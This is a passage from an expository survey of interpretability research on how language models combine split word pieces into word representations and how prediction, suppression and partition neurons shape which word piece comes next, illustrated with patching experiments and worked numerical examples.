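canonicity = cos(stream at last piece of split word, stream at single token)

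The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most of the study uses Llama-2-7b and compares the vectors at layer 30, counting its 32 layers from zero. This is just before the final layer, which reshapes the stream for predicting the next token.

The model is also more likely to make the same prediction after a split word as after the unsplit word when the split has a higher canonicity score. Its top prediction for the token after the word matched 78 percent of the time in the highest-scoring fifth of splits and 24 percent of the time in the lowest-scoring fifth.

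To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP block, Busigin and Pinter built more than 12,000 pairs of split words. Each pair has one split with high canonicity and one with low canonicity, and the two share a piece. In some pairs the last piece is the same, as in po|or and err|or. The MLP block at that piece starts from the same token in both runs, so any difference must come from the earlier piece through attention. In other pairs the first piece is the same, as in fo|lder and fo|od. Attention brings over almost the same vector in both runs, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

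The patching experiment takes a component's output from the run on a successful split and inserts it into the run on a failed one. For example, it inserts the attention output from the run on po|or into the run on err|or, to test whether the model ends up with a state like the one for "poor". When the two words shared their last piece, the average similarity to the successful word was 0.44 before patching and 0.69 after patching attention in layer 1, the model's second layer. The successful splits themselves scored 0.91, so the patch closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or about 53 percent, of the gap.

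| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | po + or | err + or | 53% | at most 28% |
| first | fo + lder | fo + od | 1% | 53% |

The two 53 percent figures come from different sets of pairs, so they cannot be added together to account for the whole effect. They do give causal evidence, at the level of whole blocks, that attention supplies the earlier piece and the MLP block combines the pieces, as described earlier.

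Two controls support this interpretation. Attention in layer 1 also carries information between ordinary neighbouring words, so the researchers tried a similar patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure. They also measured how often the top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word. When the last piece was shared, patching attention raised agreement from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9 percent. Patching the MLP block when the first piece was shared had a similar effect.

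Attention supplies only part of the word's representation. Three heads account for most of attention's effect, and the vectors they write have an average cosine of only 0.05 with the word's own embedding. The MLP block supplies much of the rest. When Busigin and Pinter set its layer 1 output to zero at the last piece of successful splits, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

How the MLP block does this is less certain. Kaplan and colleagues think that the MLP layers look the word up in a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because scaling the MLP output up or down changes canonicity smoothly. But the experiment scales the block's output after it has been computed, and scaling a vector that came from a lookup could also produce a smooth curve.

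The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but at different depths. In the six models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, one to five layers were enough to close 80 percent of the gap for two-token words. The five models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. BLOOM uses a third method and fell in between. Size, tokenizer and training data did not explain the difference. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama-2-7b, two-token splits reached 80 percent by layer 2 and six-token splits by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing on information from the first one.

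### When the pieces do not combine

A model can receive all the letters of a word and still fail to combine them. When "advanced" is split as ad|vanced, Llama-2-7b predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does when the word is a single token. When the split is advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating "d" as the beginning of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

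This split is the one a grammarian would make. The same is true of "shown", where sh|own has a canonicity of 0.96 and show|n only 0.29. After show|n, the model's top prediction is "ights", as in "nights". A plausible reason is that "advance" and "show" are already complete words, and a single letter can begin many others. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since cr|ied also fails while c|ried works. The researchers chose these examples, which have unusually large differences, to illustrate the problem.

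A model can have both "advance" and "d" available without its later layers treating them as one word. A neuron that fires on "d" after "advance" therefore does not necessarily represent "advanced".

The study also covers only words that exist as single tokens, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare the split version with. Busigin and Pinter point out that this leaves out most rare words, technical terms and names, for which combining pieces arguably matters most. "Stragglers" would not qualify in a model that has no single token for it. A low score also does not prove failure, because a model could in principle represent the word in a different form that serves later layers equally well. The Patchscopes results do cover words that are always split, but they test repetition, so neither study fully shows how models use such words.

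### Using the word later in the text

Most of the evidence so far concerns spelling the word or predicting the token right after it. The definition requires more than this, and one experiment by Kaplan and colleagues comes closer to meeting it. They asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals of countries whose names they had artificially split into two tokens, and it answered 88 percent correctly. At the name's last token, they then removed the MLP outputs that resembled the embedding of the country's name. This affected about 5 percent of the layers and lowered accuracy to 41 percent. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random lowered it only to 74 percent.

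The change was at the country's name, but the model answered later, after "is", so it had used what it computed at the last piece to retrieve a fact. One weakness of the evidence is that removing a layer's whole output also removes anything else the layer wrote. The random control accounts for the amount of damage but not for the possibility that these particular layers do other important work.

The team also tested the combined vectors as new vocabulary. They passed the vectors through linear maps learned from existing tokens, trained them briefly, and added the results to the model's input and output vocabularies. The rest of the model stayed fixed. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2 percent before the change. Averaging the pieces' embeddings instead gave 47.3 percent. The difference was much larger in Arabic, where the combined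 vectors gave 53.2 percent and the averages gave 21.1. The vector at the last token evidently contains information about the word that an average of its pieces lacks, and the model can use that vector as a single input.

In an extreme case, text is split into single characters, so the model never receives an ordinary word token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form. At each layer, they measured what share of the question's normal tokens they could decode from the states at the characters. At the best layer, the share was between 51 and 97 percent, depending on the model and question set.

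These scores alone are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses when it receives text as characters. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 54 percent and lost only 2 points, while Llama-3.2-3B had a higher score, 70 percent, and lost 36 points. Within a family of models, strong recovery in the early layers does go with smaller losses, but the comparison between families shows why decoding a word from a model isn't enough to establish that the model uses it.

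Yang and colleagues therefore removed the recovered words. For each normal token t, they changed the stream h at the positions of its characters to

h − ⟨h, w_t⟩ w_t

where w_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If w_t has length 1, this deletes the part of h that points in the token's direction and leaves the rest alone. When they did this from the early layers onwards, accuracy on the questions fell substantially. When they started in later layers, it hardly changed, although those layers often contained more recoverable words. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable early on, yet removing them did much of the damage. The likely explanation is that the model uses the words early to interpret the question, and by the later layers has already passed on what it needs.

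Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers also reduced recovery in every model and on every set of questions. So the word has to form from its own characters, and the answers depend on it. This meets the definition for words that have their own token, because the deletion was made in the question and affected the answer.

### Meaning and spelling in one vector

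A word's state also contains more than one kind of information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) worked with attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy either the meaning of an earlier word or its exact tokens. Each head multiplies a state by its value and output matrices, V and O, before adding the result to the stream. Summing the products OV over 80 heads of one type gives a matrix that extracts the information those heads copy. The researchers call the matrix for meaning a concept lens and the one for tokens a token lens.

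Feucht and colleagues tested the concept lens and the token lens with word arithmetic. If the difference between "Athens" and "Greece" captures the relation between a capital and its country, then Athens − Greece + China should land near "Beijing". This worked 47 percent of the time with the untransformed states at the last token of each word, and 80 percent of the time after the concept lens transformed them. The token lens was better for changes in written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, where it worked about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the untransformed states. Plural nouns worked with either lens, perhaps because a plural changes both the meaning and the spelling, but plural verb forms worked only with the token lens.

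This arithmetic is also a form of decoding, but its matrices come from heads that the model uses to copy words, so they are better evidence of a usable format than a classifier trained from outside. The result also means that "represents the word" can be too coarse a description. A direction in the stream might carry the spelling of "dancing" but little of its meaning, and a neuron that writes along that direction would contribute to the spelling and not the meaning.

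### What this implies for single neurons

None of these experiments isolates a neuron. Busigin and Pinter replace the output of an entire attention or MLP block, and an MLP block in Llama-2-7b has about 11,000 neurons. Kaplan and colleagues delete whole MLP outputs. Yang and colleagues delete a direction in the residual stream, to which any number of neurons may have written. The experiments show that the word is represented by a vector to which many neurons contribute, and in superposition each of those neurons also helps represent other words.

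A small network that Geiger and colleagues analyse makes it clear why a part of a representation need not represent anything on its own. Part of the network has to determine whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. It has two hidden units, which compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 if the inputs are equal, and one of them is 1 if they differ. But the first unit is also 0 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so only the two units together determine whether the inputs are equal. The later part of the network uses them together.

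A neuron that fires at the end of "Trending" may be one of many that help build the vector for that word. For the neuron to represent the word by itself, changing its activation alone would have to make later layers behave as if "Trending" had or had not occurred, in tasks beyond predicting the next token. Some neurons may pass this test for some words, but the evidence that models represent whole words does not depend on such neurons existing.

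## Neurons that raise the next piece of a word

A model's unembedding matrix has one row for each token. "Stragglers" isn't a single token, so the model can only write it by choosing "st", then "rag", then "glers". The second choice is hard because hundreds of words begin with "st".

A prediction neuron's output weights raise the logits of a small, coherent set of next tokens and leave most other logits roughly unchanged. The set may be a single piece of a word or something larger. In their study of neurons that recur across GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues show one that raises the logits of tokens for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The definition covers only the neuron's effect on the output and doesn't specify what makes the neuron fire.

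### An extra item in the output vocabulary

Elhage and colleagues found two neurons that make the next piece of a word more likely. One, in the last layer of a model, fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely. The other fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model write "nappies" as n|app|ies. In their interpretation, the model has already represented the word internally by this point, and the neuron helps turn that representation into the tokens that spell it, a process they call retokenization.

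They compare each of these neurons to an additional item in the output vocabulary, available only after certain tokens. An ordinary item's logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix with the final stream. The neuron's input weights act like such a row for "ragglers", the rest of "stragglers", since w_in · x is large when the stream x fits that ending. But "ragglers" has no logit of its own, so the neuron's output weights raise the logit for "rag" instead. Once "rag" is in the text, the model still has to predict "glers", either with another neuron or by some other route. That step is probably easier, because few words begin with "strag".

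The comparison works only if the neuron responds to more than the current token. A neuron that responded to "st" alone would promote "rag" after every "st", which would usually be wrong. To help predict "stragglers", it would also have to respond to context, such as a sentence about people falling behind in a race. Elhage and colleagues report which token the neuron fires on and which token it promotes, but not how much its activation depends on the rest of the text, so we can't tell from their report whether it represents "stragglers".

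Both examples come from the same specially designed models as the Trend|ing neuron. Elhage and colleagues write that they are not very confident in their theories of most of these neurons.

### The mirror image of detokenization

Elhage and colleagues noticed that early and late layers often seem to do opposite jobs. Early neurons recognize words that the tokenizer has split, and late neurons write such words out again as tokens. "Trending" makes the relation easy to see, although the prediction neuron in this comparison is invented:

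| | Word-detecting neuron | Prediction neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place | early layers | late layers |
| Fires at | "ing", if "Trend" came before | "Trend", if the context fits |
| Adds to the stream | information that "Trending" has occurred | a direction that raises the logit of "ing" |

The two neurons deal with the same pair of tokens, but the prediction neuron acts one position earlier.

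*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) offers some indirect support for the idea that a model's first and last layers have special roles. In its main experiment, deleting a single layer or swapping two neighbouring ones usually did surprisingly little harm. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. GPT-2 models mostly withstood a swap of the last two layers. The version published in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, again found that changes to the early and final layers did the most damage.

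This shows that the first and last layers are hard to replace, but it doesn't show that they are mirror images. The evidence for the two halves of the comparison is also uneven. Patching experiments have shown that attention and MLP blocks combine the pieces of a word in early layers, while the evidence for retokenization comes largely from single neurons that researchers picked out by inspection.

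### What one neuron does to a probability

Suppose that in an invented version of the "rag" neuron, the token "st" contributes 2 to w_in · x, a context about people lagging behind contributes another 2, and the bias is −2. If only one is present, the sum is 0 and the neuron does not fire, but if both are present, the activation is 2.0. This is the same logical AND as in the word-detecting neuron, except that the second input is the context instead of the previous token.

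If the neuron's direct logit effect on "rag" is 1.2, it adds 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4 to that token's logit. This multiplies the odds of "rag" by e²·⁴, or about 11. Suppose that "rag" would otherwise have a probability of 5 percent. Then

odds before = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds after ≈ 0.053 × 11.0 ≈ 0.58

probability after ≈ 0.58 / 1.58 ≈ 37 percent

How much the 2.4 changes the probability depends on what the rest of the model has computed. It raises a probability of 50 percent to about 92 percent, but a probability of 0.1 percent only to 1.1 percent. So the neuron does little harm when it fires in the wrong context, where "rag" is very unlikely. For the same reason, a single neuron of this strength cannot make an unlikely token the model's top prediction.

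### Finding prediction neurons from their weights

Elhage and colleagues found their examples by exploring, while Gurnee and colleagues searched for prediction neurons systematically, using the direct logit effect W_U w_out. Each neuron gets about 50,000 numbers, one per token. For a typical neuron, these numbers form a bell curve around zero. A prediction neuron has the same bell curve plus a few tokens with values far above the rest.

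Two standard statistics detect this shape. Let z be a token's entry in the list, μ the average entry and s the standard deviation. Then

skew = average of ((z − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / s)⁴

Skew is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive if the extreme values lie mostly to the right, because cubing preserves the sign. Kurtosis does not depend on the sign and grows quickly with distance from the mean, so it is high if a few values lie far out on either side. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis indicates a prediction neuron if the skew is positive and a suppression neuron if the skew is negative. A suppression neuron makes a small set of tokens less likely.

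Some invented numbers show how the statistics behave. Take 50,000 tokens whose entries are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then change a few of them:

| Tokens raised to 1.2 | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 56 |

A single raised token stands 24 standard deviations above the average, but it contributes only one of 50,000 terms to each statistic. Ten such tokens have a much larger effect on both. In one comparison, Gurnee and colleagues looked only at neurons with a kurtosis above 10, a threshold the invented neuron for a single token would just miss. This kind of search is therefore better at finding neurons for sets of tokens, such as years, than neurons for a single piece of a word.

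The statistics also don't show whether the raised tokens have anything in common. Gurnee and colleagues checked this separately by taking the automatic tests they had used on activations and applying them to the logit effects. For example, one can compare a neuron's effect on year tokens with its effect on all other tokens. Many individual neurons had very clear interpretations, and some neurons formed clusters that affected the same tokens.

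For gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, positive skew identifies a prediction neuron only in the contexts where the activation is positive.

### Where they lie

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons became common from about the middle of the network and grew more common towards the end, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them in the final layers. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies.

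GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have distorted the result. A neuron that stores more information about the current token may write along that token's embedding. In GPT-2 this is also the direction that raises the token's logit, so the neuron could look like one that predicts the token. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same results.

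Lad and colleagues extended the count to eleven models by adding Microsoft's Phi family. The number of prediction neurons peaked about 85 percent of the way through the layers. The Phi models had far more of these neurons than the others did. In some Phi layers, they made up nearly 15 percent of all neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream after each layer as though it were the last, giving a provisional prediction. These predictions moved little towards the final one in the first half of the network, and began to approach it at about the depth where prediction neurons became common. Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, also approached its final prediction more slowly. This fits the idea that prediction neurons turn the model's internal features into tokens, but the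 evidence is a correlation across layers, and attention heads and other neurons also change with depth.

Looped models run the same stack of layers several times before producing a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several of these models. Most of the models have some final layers outside the loop that run only once, and the neurons tended to be in those layers. In Ouro, however, all 24 layers belong to the loop, which runs four times in training, so its prediction and suppression neurons run in every pass.

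By the end of one pass, Ouro's stream is close to a next-token prediction. The logit lens then becomes less accurate in the early layers of the next pass and recovers only later in that pass. Blayney and colleagues interpret the dip as the model converting its state back out of a form suited to choosing tokens. If so, the location of prediction neurons depends on when the model must produce a token-like output, and they are in the late layers of ordinary models because those models produce one only once, at the end. The researchers treat the neuron counts as a secondary result because the counts depend only on the weights and cannot change from one pass to the next.

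### The " an" neuron

The best-documented prediction neuron in an ordinary model promotes the token " an", which includes the leading space. It is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Researchers found it while investigating how the model chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word that follows, which the model has not written yet.

They gave the model a prompt about picking an apple, and it predicted " an" with a probability of 64 percent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model switched to " a". They then ran the lemon prompt again and inserted activations from the apple run. Inserting the output of the whole MLP block in layer 31 restored 49 percent of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Inserting the activation of neuron 892 alone restored 50 percent. The thousands of other neurons in the block therefore contributed nothing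 on balance to this choice. The other half must have come from elsewhere in the model.

That test used only one pair of prompts, so the researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly the neuron fired, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output weights also match " an" far better than any other neuron's. They also match "An", " An" and "an", so even this neuron promotes a small group of related tokens.

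Patching the attention blocks suggested that attention in layer 26 brings information about "apple" to the position where the model has to choose the article. Five layers later, the neuron helps turn that information into a token. Information about a coming word can thus affect the choice of a token before it, although the neuron itself promotes only the article, whatever the noun is.

An article is a whole word, but the same researchers also searched GPT-2 Large for neurons and tokens that match each other much better than they match anything else. One of the five best pairs was a neuron in layer 34 and the token "an" without a space before it, which mostly continues a word that has already begun. In all five pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly correlated with the prediction of its token. So ordinary models do have neurons for predicting pieces of words, although "an" continues too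 many words for this neuron to be specific to any one of them.

The search also showed that a neuron's weights can match a token well while its activation is a poor guide to whether the model will predict that token. One neuron matched " though" well, but it also promoted " however", which the model often chose instead.

### How attention switches a prediction neuron on

For a neuron to promote "rag" only in suitable contexts, information about the context has to reach "st". Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, examined how attention heads supply this information to prediction neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. They scored each neuron by the largest dot product between its output weights and any token's embedding, and kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons per layer.

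For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 texts out of 10,000 on which it fired most strongly. They measured how much each earlier attention head contributed to the firing by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. They counted a head as active on a text if this score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

Some heads were active only on certain kinds of text. One neuron promotes "as". One head helps activate this neuron after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long", where other parts of the model must activate it. Another neuron promotes "number". One head helps activate it when the text is about a ranking, as in "peaked at number one", and a different head does so for an identifier, as in "passport number". The neuron adds the same vector to the stream in both cases, so its output does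 not distinguish a ranking from an identifier.

To test such descriptions on a larger scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head was active, and then predict from the explanation alone whether the head would be active on new texts. The average score was 0.575, compared with 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers and about 0.5 for chance. The difference between heads and random neurons is statistically significant but small. GPT-4 could not explain most heads well, and it was especially bad at describing heads that respond to a repeated phrase.

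Deleting a head reduced the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it was inactive. This supports the proposed route from head to neuron to token. The reductions were small, perhaps because other heads respond to the same contexts or take over when one is deleted.

The study covered only neurons for whole words. The same arrangement could work for "rag", with "st" supplying part of the neuron's input and heads that respond to suitable contexts supplying the rest. The invented neuron above works this way, but nobody has shown that the neuron Elhage and colleagues found does too.

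### Reading word completions from a whole layer

One can also look for completions in the weights of a layer without assuming that they belong to single neurons. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, propose a way to do this for bilinear layers. These are gated MLP layers without the Swish function, so that a neuron's activation is simply the product of two dot products:

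activation = (w · x) × (v · x)

Because this contains only products of pairs of entries in x, one can write the layer's direct effect on the logit of any token t as

xᵀ Q_t x = λ₁ (q₁ · x)² + λ₂ (q₂ · x)² + …

The symmetric matrix Q_t combines the weights of all the layer's neurons with the row for t in the unembedding matrix. Its eigenvectors q are perpendicular directions in the stream, with eigenvalues λ. A direction with a large positive eigenvalue raises the logit of t, and one with a large negative eigenvalue lowers it.

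The word "stalk", split as st|alk, can serve as an invented example. Let x₁ be the component of the stream that indicates the current token is "st", and x₂ the component that indicates a context about plants. If the layer's effect on "alk" is 2.4 × x₁ × x₂, the decomposition gives

2.4 x₁x₂ = 1.2 ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 1.2 ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

When both components are 1, the first term is 2.4 and the second is zero, so the layer adds 2.4 to the logit of "alk". If only one component is 1, the terms are 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel. The layer again computes an AND, and an analyst could read this from the weights without running the model. The computation might be spread over many neurons, none of which would stand out in a search by kurtosis.

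Pearce and colleagues tested the method mainly on small image classifiers. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by less than one percentage point. Their results for language models are preliminary and come from small models trained on simple stories. They expect that eigenvectors in language models will often mix unrelated features, as neurons do, because each text contains only a few of the many features a model has to handle. The method also requires bilinear layers, which most current models lack, although they converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to use them with a modest amount of further training.

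### Many neurons for one ending

The " an" neuron did as much as its whole layer, but this may be unusual. Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, such as years. They suggest that these neurons form an ensemble, that each makes a partly independent estimate of whether the next token belongs to the class, and that the errors tend to cancel when the model adds the estimates.

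For example, if three neurons are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Exact copies would not help, since they would all make the same errors. Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of apparently duplicate neurons and found very few true copies. This fits the ensemble idea and another suggestion of theirs, that such neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones.

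Weight decay, a standard part of training, may also encourage splitting an effect across several neurons, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A single output weight of 3 adds 9 to the penalty, while three output weights of 1 add only 3 in total. However, each additional neuron needs input weights, which are penalized too, so weight decay does not always favour the split.

Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on the ending "ing" in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They collected two equal-sized groups of passages, with 24 tokens of context in each passage. The final token was "ing" in one group and something else in the other. They looked at the position just before the final token, where the model predicts whether "ing" comes next.

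They chose neurons by comparing each neuron's direct logit effect on "ing" tokens with its effect on the rest of the vocabulary. They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained linear probes to tell from their activations which group a passage belonged to. Some probes used a single neuron's activation, and others used the activations of the k neurons that had done best individually, for increasing k.

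Every probe on a group of neurons did better than any probe on a single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, whose activation can indicate that "ing" is likely even though their output makes it less likely. Probes on these neurons did about as well as the model itself. Groups of prediction neurons did better than the model on average.

That last comparison favors the probes. A probe only has to decide whether "ing" comes next, which it does in half the passages. The model has to choose among some 50,000 tokens, and ranking "ing" second may be reasonable. The comparison between groups and single neurons is fairer, but a probe with more inputs has an advantage whatever those inputs are. The experiment did not include a group of randomly chosen late neurons, which would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the number of inputs alone.

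The result does show that the neurons carry different information about whether "ing" is coming, since a group of identical neurons would have done no better than one. The model could also use the combination, because the logit of "ing" is itself a weighted sum that includes each neuron's activation times its direct effect, much like the sum that a linear probe computes. But the probe's weights are fitted separately from the model's, and the experiment did not switch off any neurons to test how much the prediction depended on them.

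A neuron that adds 2.4 to the logit, like the invented "rag" neuron, multiplies the odds of the next piece by 11. One such neuron raises a probability of 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, two raise it to 11 percent, and three raise it to 57 percent. Several neurons of moderate strength can therefore make an unlikely piece the model's first choice, but the model can lose that prediction if one of them does not activate.

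The number of neurons that contribute to a prediction probably depends on the token. The ending "ing" completes a great many words in varied contexts, so neurons can respond to many different clues for it. Few words need "rag" after "st", so a model may have only a handful of neurons that predict it. We can't tell from the "-ing" experiment whether the neuron that Elhage and colleagues found is the main source of the prediction or one small contributor among several.

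## Neurons that lower tokens, and neurons that decide whether a word goes on

Some neurons affect the next piece of a word without making any particular piece more likely. A suppression neuron's output weights lower the logits of a small set of related next tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues show one in GPT-2 Medium that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and another that lowers the logits of tokens for years.

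### Lowering a token that is likely to come next

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set, as when "1970" follows. They suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. When a year is implausible, its logit is already low, so lowering it further would change little.

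Suppose that in certain contexts the rest of the model gives years a combined probability of 90 percent, but a year follows only 70 percent of the time. Lowering the logit of every year by 1.35 multiplies the odds by about 0.26, which brings the 90 percent down to 70. Training minimizes the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If we treat the choice as simply "year" or "no year", then

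average loss before = −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.76

average loss after = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

The neuron makes the prediction worse in the seven cases out of ten where a year does follow. It still helps on average, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

This makes the neuron easy to misinterpret. Suppose it fires at 10,000 positions in a text of a million tokens, and a year follows 7,000 of them. If the text contains 10,000 years, the neuron fires before 70 percent of them and at only 0.3 percent of other positions. Someone who looked only at its activations would call it a neuron that predicts years, while someone who looked only at its output weights would see that it lowers years and might conclude that it fires where years don't belong. Similarly, a neuron that fires on "st" mostly when "rag" follows may be lowering "rag".

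The ensemble idea that Gurnee and colleagues propose for prediction neurons also applies to suppression neurons. If some neurons raise the logits of years and others lower them, the sum can be better calibrated than any single contribution. In a well-calibrated model, tokens given a 70 percent probability come next about 70 percent of the time.

Suppression neurons may do more than calibrate predictions. They make a prediction less certain when they lower the top token, but more certain when they lower its competitors. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models the provisional predictions become less certain in the final layers, where suppression neurons are most common. They take this as a sign that the neurons sometimes reduce overconfidence, and suggest that at other times they remove tokens that compete with the top one.

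Switching neurons off gives more direct evidence. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured which neurons mattered most for each of ten million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped neurons that kept appearing together and tested the groups on new prompts. One group consists of two neurons in layer 29 of 32 that lower the probability of the word "fraction". After a prompt ending in "we could conceivably give", the model's top prediction was "fractions", with a probability of 21 percent. Removing the two neurons raised the probability to 74 percent, so the neurons had reduced the odds of "fractions" by a factor of about 11. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether 21 percent was the better estimate, because that depends on how often "fractions" follows in such contexts.

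Another of their groups consists of six neurons, spread over layers 2 to 14, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of these neurons barely harmed the prediction, but removing several began to disrupt it, which fits the idea that their contributions overlap.

In models with gated neurons, whether a neuron suppresses a word may depend on the context. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that makes forms of "again" less likely when its activation is positive. Its strongest positive activations often occur on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may keep the model from choosing the similar word "again". But after "once", where "again" is a natural continuation, the activation is weakly negative, so the neuron makes "again" more likely.

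### Removing the token just read

A neuron can also lower the model's score for the token it has just read. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found many such neurons in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Most of these models use an activation function that sets every negative sum to exactly zero, which makes it easy to tell whether a neuron is active.

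The researchers looked for token detectors, neurons that fire if and only if the current token is one of a few particular tokens, whatever came before. They started with neurons for which at most five tokens accounted for 95 percent of activations. Among each neuron's top tokens, they kept only those that triggered it at least 95 percent of the time they occurred. They then required the remaining tokens to account for at least 95 percent of the neuron's activations. These requirements exclude neurons that respond to their tokens only in some contexts and neurons that often respond to other tokens.

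The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that meet these criteria. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". These neurons are much more specific than those in the compound-word study, which fired on many unrelated phrases. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers process a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual tokens.

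For over 80 percent of the detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that trigger them. The same weights also raise tokens that often come next:

| Fires on | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| title, titles | holder, holders | title, titles |
| weather | patterns, conditions | weather |
| school, schools | district, girl, boy | school, schools |

The stream at "title" starts as the embedding of "title" and must become a prediction of what follows. Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons explicitly remove the current token from the stream. Other researchers had assumed that the token was only obscured by what later blocks add.

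The weights can also be interpreted slightly differently. OPT, like GPT-2, uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so subtracting the direction for "title" both removes information about what the model has read and makes the model less likely to write "title" twice in a row. Gerstner and Schütze describe the OPT detectors in terms of the second effect, as neurons that suppress repetitions.

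Either way, these neurons differ from the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe. The year neuron lowers tokens that may be about to appear, while the "title" neuron lowers a token that has just appeared. A list of lowered tokens looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the list with both the current token and the next one wherever the neuron fires.

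If "stragglers" is split into "st", "rag" and "glers", a neuron that detects "rag" might lower "rag" and raise "glers" among other common continuations. But it would do so whether or not the previous token was "st", and would carry no information about "stragglers" beyond what "rag" itself provides. Such neurons alone also could not explain the erasure that Feucht and colleagues found at the end of "Star Wars" but not at "Star", since a token detector fires on its token wherever it occurs.

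The OPT result may not carry over to current models. In the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, neurons that write against what they read are mostly in later layers, whereas comparable neurons in OPT and GPT-2 are mostly in early layers. The comparison is inexact because Voita and colleagues identify detectors by their activations, while Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by their weights.

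### Ending a word or continuing it

Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which divide most of the vocabulary into two groups and raise the logits of one while lowering those of the other. Their example, from GPT-2 Medium, raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not. The logit effects of a partition neuron have a high variance because it shifts so many tokens.

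In GPT-2's vocabulary, " rag" with a leading space begins a new word, and "rag" without one usually continues the current word. When the neuron's activation is positive, it therefore favours ending the word over continuing it.

To see what this does, suppose that the model has read "under" and that the tokenizer splits "undergo" and "underline" after "under". The neuron raises every token with a space by 1 and lowers every other token by 1. This multiplies the odds of a space by e², or about 7.4:

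| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| any token beginning with a space | 40% | 83% |
| go | 40% | 11% |
| line | 20% | 6% |

The neuron makes both longer words less likely, but "go" remains twice as likely as "line". It affects whether the word continues, but not the choice between continuations. After "st", it would likewise lower "rag" along with every other ending.

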